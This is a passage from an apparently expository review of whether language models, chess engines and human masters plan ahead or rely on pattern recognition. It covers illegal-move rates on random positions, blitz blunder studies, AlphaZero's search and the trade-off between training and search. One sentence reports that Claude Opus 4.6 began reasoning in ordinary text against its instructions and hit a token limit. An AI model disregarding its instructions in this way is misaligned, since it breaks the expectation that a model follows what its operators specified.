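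| Model and reasoning setting | Familiar | Intermediate | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, minimal | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

The moves also got worse. Pleiss and colleagues measured this by centipawn loss, which is an engine's estimate, in hundredths of a pawn, of how much worse a move is than the best one. They capped the loss at 1,000 and assigned that value to every illegal move. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost 11.7 centipawns per move in familiar positions and 299, about the value of a knight, in random ones. With minimal reasoning, even its legal moves in random positions were no better than legal moves picked at random.

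For comparison, the researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, on the same positions, with two seconds for each. Its average loss ranged from 3.9 centipawns in familiar positions to 53.7 in random ones, and it made no illegal moves. An engine can therefore play well even in random positions.

But Leela looks ahead using a tree search, and its loss still grew about 14-fold, compared with about 25-fold for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. So a steep fall in quality can't by itself show that a system doesn't plan. Some of the fall comes from the positions, since a careless move rarely does much harm in a quiet opening but may lose a queen in a random position.

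### What do the illegal moves show?

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should get slower in an unfamiliar position but not make illegal moves more often.

However, the random positions make the rules harder to follow in one way, because the side to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions. A player in check must get out of it at once, so one who overlooks the check will probably make an illegal move. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning struggled almost only with checks, making illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and 0.9% of the others. Older models struggled whether or not they were in check. Even when GPT-4o was not in check, its rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in intermediate positions to 51.7% in random ones.

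GPT-5 failed in two ways on one of the random positions. White is in check but has a pawn one step from promotion, and moving the king to b6 keeps a winning advantage. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal knight capture that left its king in check. With moderate reasoning, it answered the check with a legal knight capture, but Black could then give check with the queen and stop the pawn. The illegal move suggests that the model misread the board. The legal blunder is better evidence of poor look-ahead, because Black's reply was only one ply later.

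Claude Opus 4.6's high rate of illegal moves in the random positions is partly due to a token limit. In 40% of these positions, the model began to reason in ordinary text, against its instructions, and reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. Excluding those answers lowers the rate from 72.0% to 54.3%.

Nobody has given these positions to people. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time on a simplified check-detection task, even in an unfamiliar notation. People would probably make few illegal moves on a random board, but the quality of their moves is less clear.

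### How GPT-5 spent its reasoning

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 wrote about five times as much in random positions as in familiar ones. The table compares its results with those at minimal reasoning.

| | Familiar | Intermediate | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per position | 3,426 | 11,800 | 16,953 |
| Reduction in centipawn loss | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| Reduction per 1,000 tokens | 22.5% | 7.2% | 3.8% |

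Pleiss and colleagues' inference from the falling return per token, that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, seems too strong. The return per token (bottom row) is the reduction (middle row) divided by the number of tokens (top row). Since a reduction can't exceed 100%, positions that get several times as many tokens will almost always look inefficient. A search program would also need more computation in complicated positions. The middle row is more informative. Reasoning helped most in the intermediate positions, which were not in the database, and it eliminated illegal moves there. The model can't have done that by remembering the positions, although it may have relied on smaller patterns within them.

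### How well do newer models play?

Pleiss and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview at a reasoning setting where it can barely play chess. The model's strength depends heavily on this setting. On the independent leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, it is rated 328 at minimal reasoning and 1866 at medium. A program that plays random legal moves is rated 400.

Stronger models have come out since. These were some of the leaderboard's ratings in November 2026:

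| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, none | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5, medium | 1085 | 688 to 1482 | 22 |

The three newest models play like good club players, and at least 98% of their moves are legal on the first attempt. Their exact ratings are uncertain and depend on the opponents. ChessBench, another rating list, put GPT-6 Astra at 1531 with high reasoning in October 2026.

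These ratings don't show that the newer models plan more. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which came out in 2023 and writes no reasoning, has a higher rating than GPT-5. A rating also may not reflect the language model's own play. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), a model called Queen plays at 2697 with a network from Leela inside it and at 514 without it.

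Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, ran a tournament between leading models as of February 2026 and found that the models stayed roughly level in the opening and separated in the middlegame. This could be because they all remember openings but differ in what they can do afterwards, or because some are slightly better on every move and pull ahead gradually.

Nobody appears to have repeated the random-position test on models released since mid-2026, and the older results may not hold for them. To support their wider claim about unfamiliar tasks, Pleiss and colleagues note that when ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring and solving unknown environments, was released, leading models scored below 1%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

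Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) offers a fairer comparison with people. It has 100 positions, each with a single best move, taken from simulated games that began with six random moves by each side. In December 2025 no leading model found more than 40% of the best moves. Five people tried about 20 puzzles each. The best two got 75%, and a player rated 2265 got 50%. These positions are therefore hard for strong players too, and a low score doesn't rule out planning.

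### Networks trained only on chess

A small network can score well on chess puzzles if its training data resembles them. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a language model with 25 million parameters, to give the best move in a position. On puzzles with a forced checkmate in up to three moves, a version trained on 13.3 million other puzzles found the right move in 81.7% of positions. ChessGPT, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on games, puzzles and chess websites, found it in 27.9%.

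Another version of KinGPT, trained on positions from games between copies of Stockfish, found only 2.2% and made legal moves 28.3% of the time. Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the benchmark scores of chess-trained language models. The contrast between the two versions supports this less strongly than it appears to, because the version trained on games had about 240 times fewer training positions, which may have been too few for it to learn the rules.

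Tang also told some models how many moves away the checkmate was. This hint should help a planner, which would then know what to look for and how far to search. ChessGPT's accuracy barely changed, from 27.9% to 30.5%. RedPajama, a general model of the same size, made legal moves 19.3% of the time without the hint and 3.1% with it. ChessGPT's small gain and RedPajama's sensitivity to wording suggest that neither model used the hint to search.

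Patterns can also carry over to strange boards. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters and no search program to imitate Stockfish's moves. They excluded from its training data every position where a side had extra pieces from pawn promotion, such as three white queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network's moves were still legal in about 97% of such positions. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal.

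Following the rules on an unfamiliar board mostly requires knowing how the pieces move, which a network can learn from examples. This weakens the case for using the legality of a system's moves to judge whether it can plan.

Move quality was less consistent. In puzzles with the kinds of position excluded from training, the network chose Stockfish's top move 67.7% of the time, almost as often as in ordinary puzzles (70.5%). On the boards full of knights, it did so 2.0% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates the failure, since a side with that many extra pieces may have dozens of winning moves. The puzzle result shows that a network can succeed in positions unlike its training data without an explicit search.

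### Shuffled starts and new rules

In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are little help. A small version of Ruoss and colleagues' search-free network was rated 2054 on Lichess in standard chess but 1539 in Chess960. The network of Mészáros and colleagues had nearly the same Lichess rating in both games, 1550 and 1571, but against weakened versions of Stockfish it dropped from third place out of six to fifth. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results differ because human opponents also lose the benefit of memorised openings, while Stockfish searches for its moves in either game. A system's apparent dependence on memory therefore varies partly with its opponents. Chess960 is also a mild change, because the pieces move as usual and the goal is the same.

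A stronger test changes the rules so that the old answer becomes wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked language models whether 400 short openings were legal. Half were legal only with the normal setup and half only with the swapped one, so a model that ignored the swap would get every answer wrong. The paper also asked the models where the knights and bishops now stood, which helps distinguish a failure to understand the change from a failure to apply it.

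Researchers who test planning by changing the rules should tell the model the new rule. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), models had to infer how invented chess pieces moved, for example exactly two squares diagonally. A model that fails at this may never have found the rule, so its failure is weak evidence that it couldn't plan with it.

### Asking the AI to lose

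Changing the goal doesn't change the board or the rules, so a system that plans can reuse all its knowledge of which moves lead to which positions. In the earlier minimax example, taking a pawn with the queen looked better at first, but moving the rook was better once Black's reply was counted. Suppose White now wants to lose and Black still plays to win.

| How White chooses | Move when trying to win | Move when asked to lose |
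|---|---|---|
| Compares positions after Black's reply | Rook to open file | Queen takes pawn |
| Compares positions right after White's move | Queen takes pawn | Rook to open file |
| Plays the capture out of habit | Queen takes pawn | Queen takes pawn |
| Looks ahead but can't take in the new goal | Rook to open file | Rook to open file |

Each way of choosing gives a different pair of moves. In the last row, the system plans but still fails the test. A real experiment would need many positions and less familiar goals, such as getting a particular knight to a particular corner, because a model may recognise giving away the queen as a typical blunder and do it without looking ahead.

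Language models can receive a new goal in words, but they may not use it. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) found that a 125-million-parameter model had learned to aim for checkmate from the games in its training data, not from the instruction that named checkmate as the goal. Rewriting that instruction would probably not have changed its play.

Mészáros and colleagues came close to a changed-goal test with Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. Their network had trained only on ordinary chess. Against weakened versions of an engine made for chess variants, it won 31 of 250 games as White and apparently 45 of 250 as Black. (Their text gives 76 wins as Black, but according to their table of results 76 is the total for both colours.)

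Mészáros and colleagues interpret the network's games as Black as evidence of partial adaptation to a new objective. However, the network received only the position, with no information that the goal had changed. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess and is also what Black needs to do in Horde, so existing habits are enough to explain these wins, just as habit can explain success in a weak devaluation test.

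*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tests GPT-6 Astra on 12 tasks. In seven of them, the model is given a final position and must find a legal game that reaches it in exactly a given number of plies, between 35 and 60. Both sides cooperate, so the strength of a move doesn't matter and ordinary chess habits hardly help. Finding such a game is planning in the classical AI sense. In the other five tasks, the model has to deduce which moves must have come last.

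In October 2026, Astra at high reasoning effort got 2 of 24 attempts right without tools and 6 of 24 when it could run code. In one failure, it found a legal game of 47 plies and treated the order of events in that game as the only possible one. It then declared a 45-ply game impossible because a pawn on g6 would block a bishop, but the bishop could have passed through g6 before the pawn arrived.

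These rates make Astra look worse than it is, since Pricope selected most of the tasks partly because Astra had failed them. Without tools, Astra solved 11 of the original 58 tasks in both of its two attempts. The puzzles are also by expert composers, and there is no human baseline. Successes without tools are more informative than failures, because a model that had not seen the published solution could hardly construct a long game leading to an unfamiliar position just by recognising good moves. When the model can use code, a program it has written may do the search.

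## How much of a master's skill remains when thinking time is cut?

A master can recognise a familiar pattern within a second, but calculating a long line can take minutes, so a time limit should interfere with search more than with recognition. If strong players' advantage comes mainly from search, a tight limit should worsen their play more than it worsens weaker players' and remove much of that advantage. They should keep most of it if it comes mainly from recognition.

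Masters still play very well at speed, but they make clearly more mistakes than in slower games. These results don't settle how much of their skill comes from search, because players can calculate a little in a few seconds and can recognise more patterns when they have longer.

### The case for recognition

In 1988 Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared the quality of moves by masters and class B players in speed games and normal games. The loss of quality at speed seemed small, but their measure was weak. Gobet describes the criticism that two grandmasters judged the moves subjectively, and that their judgements did not separate masters from class B players even in normal games. The two groups differed by at least 400 Elo points, so a measure that missed this gap could easily miss the effect of a time limit too.

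In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) studied matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once. He had to divide his thinking time among the boards, yet his results were only slightly below his usual standard. With four more matches included, his median performance was 2682 Elo. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes much more to skill at this level than looking ahead does.

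The word "slightly" is open to dispute. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, put Kasparov's drop at 100 rating points, enough to move him from first to about tenth in the world at the time. A player rated 100 points below an opponent scores about 36%, so at the strength he showed against a whole team, Kasparov would have lost a match to himself at his usual strength. He also still had time to calculate on each board.

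Burns (2004) studied blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*. Across three samples of blitz tournaments, results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, although players had less than 5% of the normal time.

The correlation between strength at normal chess and at blitz shows that the best players at one are mostly also the best at the other, but not how well they play blitz. If every player lost exactly 300 rating points at speed, the correlation would be perfect. It would also be high if the players who calculate best in three minutes also calculate best in seven seconds.

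### Does a faster clock bring players closer together?

A more direct test is whether blitz narrows the gap between strong and weak players. Burns predicted that it would, because blitz restricts search, and that the gap would narrow less among stronger players. The tournament results supported both predictions.

Van Harreveld and colleagues compared games played under different time limits, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. In both settings, skill differences predicted results less well as the time limits got tighter. They concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Burns's second prediction.

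Fast games may be harder to predict simply because they contain more slips. Suppose the stronger player normally scores 64%, and that at high speed a tenth of games are decided by a slip that either player is equally likely to make. The stronger player's score falls to 0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 50%, or 62.6%. The gap between the players narrows even though neither has lost any ability to search. A smaller gap is therefore fairly weak evidence that the stronger player's advantage came from search.

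### Chabris and Hearst against Gobet

In 2003 Chabris and Hearst counted the mistakes leading grandmasters made in rapid, blindfold and classical games. The rapid and blindfold games came from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, and the classical games, used for comparison, were between the same players. In blindfold games, players cannot see the position. Chabris and Hearst checked the moves with a chess program and generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice.

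| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Less than 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | About the same as rapid | 7.63 |

The classical games had reliably fewer blunders than the other two types, and stricter definitions of a blunder gave the same pattern. Chabris and Hearst called the decline in rapid games "definite and substantial" and took it as evidence against the view that recognition matters more than search.

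In an unpublished reply, Gobet used the same figures to defend the view that skill rests mainly on recognition. Blunders rose by 36.5% when players had less than a sixth of the time, but by only 0.183 percentage points as a share of all moves. He argued that if search were the key to skill, such a large cut in time should have hurt play more.

Both percentages are correct, but neither measures how much the extra blunders matter. In a game of 49 moves, about the average for the rapid games, a player would blunder about once in four games at the classical rate and once in three at the rapid rate. That difference is serious in games between grandmasters, who consider an advantage of 1.5 pawns enough to win.

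Gobet also pointed out that nobody could judge the size of the rise without knowing how often weaker players blunder. A later analysis by Joe Doliner offers a rough yardstick. Doliner ran a chess engine over almost 5 million moves, and Slashdot's *When Chess Players Blunder* reports that a gain of 600 rating points roughly halved the number of mistakes. On that trend, 36.5% more blunders corresponds to a loss of

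600 × log₂(1.365) ≈ 270 points.

Doliner used a different engine and counted only errors of two pawns or more, and the trend may not hold among grandmasters. Still, the comparison suggests that the loss was more than slight.

### What would a search-only account predict?

Gobet's argument depends on the number of nodes a player visits being proportional to thinking time, which is plausible. But it predicts a larger rise in blunders only if blunders also increase steeply as the number of nodes falls. If the blunder rate were inversely proportional to the number of nodes, a sixfold cut in thinking time would have raised it from 5 to about 30 per 1,000 moves.

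A search tree grows exponentially with depth, so a theory based on search doesn't have to predict a drastic loss of skill when thinking time is cut. If a player considers b moves at every node, a tree d plies deep ends in about bᵈ positions. Cutting the tree to a sixth of its size reduces its depth by log 6 / log b plies.

| Moves considered at each node (b) | Plies lost when time falls to a sixth |
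|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 0.5 |

A player who searches three moves at each node loses 1.6 plies of depth. If each lost ply raised the blunder rate by 21%, the total rise would be the 36.5% that Chabris and Hearst found, so a player who relied entirely on search could produce their result. Relying on search alone would lead to a much larger rise only if the last ply or two prevented a great many blunders and players couldn't save time on moves that need little thought.

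Gobet adds that recognition models are less sensitive to a cut in nodes because their search is highly selective. The calculation suggests the opposite, because a cut in nodes reduces search depth more when a player considers fewer moves at each node. Selective players could still suffer less if their patterns lead them to the right move early. But Gobet didn't derive a blunder rate from his SEARCH model or any other recognition model, so his side of the dispute also lacks a precise prediction to test.

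The measurements are uncertain as well. Gobet objects that the statistical test treated moves as independent, although one blunder may make another more likely. He adds that a few players may have made most of the blunders. The program also detected only gross errors, but small errors often add up to decide top games.

Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked the same rapid games with a newer program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves instead of 6.85. They accepted the conclusion about classical and rapid games without retesting it. In the Monaco tournaments from 2002 to 2007, the rapid rate was only 5.84. The drop from 7.21 is about three quarters as large as the original difference between classical and rapid play.

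Jeremic, a grandmaster, thinks players had adapted to the shorter time limits that most tournaments introduced from 2000. The later players also had higher ratings, which could explain some of the improvement. If practice at playing fast explains the rest, how much a time limit weakens play depends partly on what players are used to.

### First moves and final choices

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving a player one position and comparing the first move that comes to mind with the final choice, as Moxley and colleagues did in 2012. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) summarizes their finding by saying that players are better off thinking. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) lists the study among several in which both experts and novices tended to find better moves with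 more time.

The best players may be an exception. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition*, tested 34 players in three groups. Time pressure lowered move quality in the two weaker groups but not among the grandmasters, whose ratings averaged 2506. The recognition account predicts this result, but with only about ten players per group, the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

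Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 players, most of them weaker than the original masters. Players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to enter other candidates, and then four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. The table gives the average expert rating of their moves, where higher is better.

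| Type of position | Move after 15 seconds | Final choice | Players who kept their first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | 2.22 | 3.11 | 28% |
| Strategic | 2.41 | 2.75 | 47% |

The improvement was larger in the tactical positions, where the best move depends more on concrete threats and replies. That fits the idea that players used the extra minutes to calculate, but there were only two positions of each type, so the difference could also come from the particular positions. Raab and colleagues conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with the average improvement.

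### When is it worth thinking longer?

In a real game, players decide for themselves how long to spend on each move. Russek and colleagues examined whether they spend the time where it helps most, using about 12.5 million games played on Lichess in 2019. Their measure is the value of computation, which is how much a deep search improves the chosen move:

ΔU = U(m_deep) − U(m_shallow)

m_shallow is the move that the engine Stockfish chooses after searching one ply ahead, and m_deep is the best move it finds by searching about 15 plies. U is the deep search's estimate of the chance of winning after each move, ignoring the clock. If the two searches choose the same move, the value of computation is zero.

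In one of their examples, Black can take a pawn with the queen, and a one-ply search recommends it. The deep search finds that this exposes Black's king, so White can sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. Black should offer to trade queens instead. As an invented illustration, if Black had a 5% chance of winning after the capture and 45% after offering the trade, the value of computation would be the difference between them, 0.40.

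Players thought longer where this value was higher, under all 11 time limits. When the value was 0.4 rather than zero, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move in ten-minute games and about 0.67 seconds more in one-minute games. The relationship was stronger among higher-rated players, although Russek and colleagues describe the increase as modest. The relationship also held when they took the shallow move from a model that imitates weaker players, so it wasn't only due to Stockfish's first choices resembling those of strong players.

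Players can't know the value of a search before they have done it. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected value, which treats the result of the deep search as uncertain for each of five candidate moves and averages over the possible results. It is high when several moves look about equally good and a search could easily change their order. This measure predicted thinking time better, and players spent longer on positions where it was high even when the deep search would only have confirmed their first choice.

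The study doesn't identify how players judge that a position deserves more time. They may recognise it as a critical type, or they may start calculating, notice a problem and keep going. If they recognise it, pattern recognition helps determine how much they plan, and strong players use their time better partly because they are better at recognising critical positions.

This also weakens the argument from the Monaco games. A player short of time can cut the least useful thinking first, so cutting the time by five sixths may remove less than five sixths of the benefit.

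Kuperwajs and colleagues studied two positions that came up thousands of times under different time limits. In the one where calculation could improve the move, weaker players chose much better moves in slower games. Stronger players improved less because they already played good moves in the fastest games. Their smaller gain doesn't rule out search as the main source of their advantage, since they had less room to improve and may have found the right move by calculating quickly. Players also chose their own time limits, so those in fast and slow games may have differed in other ways.

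The effect of time depends heavily on the position. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied computer-solved positions from several million games. They found that the proportion of available moves that were blunders predicted errors better than the player's skill or the time available. Collins, in *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)*, reports that time made little difference to error rates unless a player had less than ten seconds left.

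Comparing quick and slow moves from ordinary games can also mislead, because players take longer over hard positions. Their slow moves may be worse than their quick ones even if thinking helped. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2022) say it is still an open question whether slow or fast decisions are better.

### What does a time limit take away?

The argument that blitz skill comes from recognition assumes that players have almost no time to calculate, but they may be able to calculate more than the average time per move suggests. Innovations Report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger* gives that average as 7.5 seconds. Gobet's Swiss masters mentioned about five nodes per minute when they thought aloud, which would allow less than one node per blitz move. Silent thought is probably faster, though, and players don't spend the same time on every move. In a 40-move game at that average,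 a player who makes 20 moves in two seconds each, many of them from memory, has 13 seconds for each of the other 20.

*There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) challenges the assumption that fast games leave no time to calculate, and reports that calculation accuracy increases with expertise. A strong player's success at blitz may therefore come partly from calculating short lines quickly and correctly. Campitelli and Gobet, whose strong players searched widely in difficult positions, also tested players with a limit of ten seconds per decision. They concluded that knowledge in long-term memory supports both extensive search and rapid evaluation.

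Extra thinking time helps pattern recognition as well as calculation, because players keep recognising patterns as they search. Chabris and Hearst accept that more time allows skilled players to "recognize more patterns as well as to analyze ahead", and Gobet replies that his SEARCH model predicts this. Since both sides agree, counting blunders at different speeds can't show which is right.

Testing a player with and without a time limit shows how much further thinking improves their moves in a given kind of position. If the improvement is small, the player may have recognised the answer, calculated it quickly or faced an easy choice. Search depth can also change without affecting the result, as the four-in-a-row experiment with time limits suggested. A researcher can cut a program's search steps without changing its learned judgement of positions, but a chess clock can't isolate search in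 this way in a person.

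## What happens to a learned agent when its computation is cut or increased?

When researchers switch off AlphaZero's search and leave its neural network unchanged, the program drops several hundred Elo points. Much of its strength therefore comes from looking ahead. Results are harder to interpret for networks that have no separate search to switch off. Some of them do better with extra steps before acting, but they may be using those steps either to plan or to finish processing the board.

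### How AlphaZero combines recognition and search

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and no other knowledge of the game. Its single neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an expected result between −1 (loss) and +1 (win), so it serves as both a policy network and a value network.

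The search builds a tree through repeated visits. Each visit starts from the present position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated yet. At every position on the way, it follows the move a with the highest score on this formula, which *AlphaViT* (2024) sets out:

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found so far after playing move a in position s. P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for that move. N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move there, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that have a high probability under the policy network and that the search has seldom tried.

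Suppose White can again take a pawn with the queen or move a rook to an open file, and can also push a pawn. In this invented example, the policy network gives these moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1, let Q be 0 for an untried move, and let N(s) start at 1 because the network has already evaluated the position once.

| Visit | Score of queen takes pawn | Score of rook move | Score of pawn push | Line followed | Value found for White |
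|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Queen takes pawn | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.14 | Queen takes pawn, Black takes the queen | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.17 | Rook to open file | +0.1 |

The first visit goes to the capture, the move to which the policy network gives the highest probability, and the value network rates the resulting position well because of the extra pawn. On the second visit the capture scores 0.2 + 0.6 × √2 / 2 = 0.62, so the search follows it again, one ply further, and finds Black's reply. The average value of the capture falls to −0.3 and its score to 0.05, so the third visit goes to the rook move. After many more visits, the program plays the move it has visited most.

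AlphaZero evaluates a move by averaging the values it finds below it, whereas a minimax search passes back a single value. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging lets the network's errors cancel out, while minimax carries the largest errors to the top of the tree. The policy network also makes the search very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero won their 100-game match with 28 wins and no losses.

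### How search becomes recognition

During training, AlphaZero makes 800 visits before each move and then uses the visit counts to teach the policy network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target for each move as

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

where N(a) is the number of visits to move a from the present position. When τ is 1, the target is simply the move's share of the visits. If the search in the example ends with 80 visits to the capture, 680 to the rook move and 40 to the pawn push, the targets are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05.

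Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a)

plus a penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game, v is the result the network predicted, and p(a) is the probability it gave to each move. The first term improves the value estimates. The second pulls the policy towards the search's conclusions, and in the example it falls from 1.19 to 0.52 if the network learns the targets perfectly.

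The next time a similar position comes up, the network proposes the rook move immediately, and the search can use its visits to examine the moves that follow. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, as becoming "its own teacher". A move that required search early in training can later come from recognition, much as the brain's planning system may train its habit system.

The loop helps only if the search chooses better than the network does alone. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that this requires sufficiently accurate value estimates. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) states that even then, training on visit counts doesn't guarantee a better policy, although it has worked extremely well in practice.

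### Playing without search

Under the strictest time limit, the program can't search, so either the policy network or the value network chooses the move. Using the value network still means looking one ply ahead. Ruoss and colleagues included both options in their tournament between programs. The table gives Elo ratings, with the share of puzzles solved in brackets.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | Search with 400 visits |
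|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |

AlphaZero's policy network alone is rated 693 points below the full program and would score about 2% against it. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a more recent chess program whose rating rose from 1,658 with the policy network alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, so even a program that is known to search can gain little from more computation once it already has a lot.

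Ruoss and colleagues' own network learned from Stockfish's evaluations and has no search to remove. Its tournament rating was 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish at the setting that produced the training data. Doubling the network from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues are unsure whether a larger network would close the gap. They also note that the network receives only the current position, so it can't detect when the game is heading for a draw by repetition, and that it makes occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may punish more severely than people do.

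Its rating of 2895 against people also needs some care. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks like this one because the only results against people come from fast games on Lichess and a five-game exhibition. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that exhibition, in which a Leela policy network won all five games against a player rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues are right to be cautious, because a fast game limits how much the human can calculate without weakening the network.

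Newer networks play better without search than older ones did. In *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a policy network trained on Leela's searches reached 2374 on the same scale as Ruoss and colleagues' network, with less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. It solved slightly fewer puzzles than their network, 93.5% against 94.2%. Puzzle skill and playing strength diverged more sharply when Miłosz and colleagues trained a network further on puzzles alone. That network made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a network plays whole games.

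### Pattern recognition or compressed planning?

Ruoss and colleagues consider their network more than a pattern recogniser. A transformer could in principle run a search step by step across its layers. To test how much depth matters, they trained small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers.

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 54.7% | 40.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 79.5% |

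Adding layers helps up to a point, but this is weak evidence of search. Recognising a complicated pattern also takes several layers, because a network has to find the pieces on a line before it can tell that one of them is pinned. The dip at four layers suggests that something besides the number of layers affected the scores.

Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is a poor way to learn to play without one. The move a search selects isn't always the best one for a player that can't search. A sacrifice, for example, may win only if the player calculates the follow-up correctly. The training positions also come from games played with search, and a player without it will reach different ones. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained a Chessformer network further by having it play itself without search. Its accuracy on checkmates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%, and its playing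 strength stayed the same or rose slightly. These gains are small, so the mismatch may not weaken the network much.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. "Compressed planning" describes where a network's knowledge came from, which leaves open whether the network plans when it chooses a move. An enormous search could have produced even Shannon's imaginary dictionary of chess moves.

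Researchers can also cut computation short within a single pass. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that a Leela policy network preferred after each of its 15 layers. Playing the sixth layer's moves gave a rating of 993, the twelfth layer's gave 1117, and the last layer's gave 2268. Training rewards only the final output, so earlier layers may hold useful results in a form that the output stage can't use. The late jump in rating therefore doesn't show that the network does most of its calculation at the end.

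### Exchanging training for search

If training turns search into recognition, an agent with more training should need less search to play equally well. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off between training and search in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved copies during training, and tested a selection on the 9 by 9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

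Each tenfold increase in training computation could cut the computation an agent needs during play to reach the same strength by a factor of about 15. If the network stays the same size, an agent that has to search 225 nodes to reach a certain strength would need about 15 nodes with ten times as much training, and one node with a hundred times as much, which means it wouldn't look ahead at all. Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play than in training. He explains the result by noting that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

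The agents searched 64 nodes per move during training, so part of the training computation was search. But *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes in a reanalysis that this number was constant. When the same trained network plays better with a larger search tree, the improvement must therefore come from the search during play.

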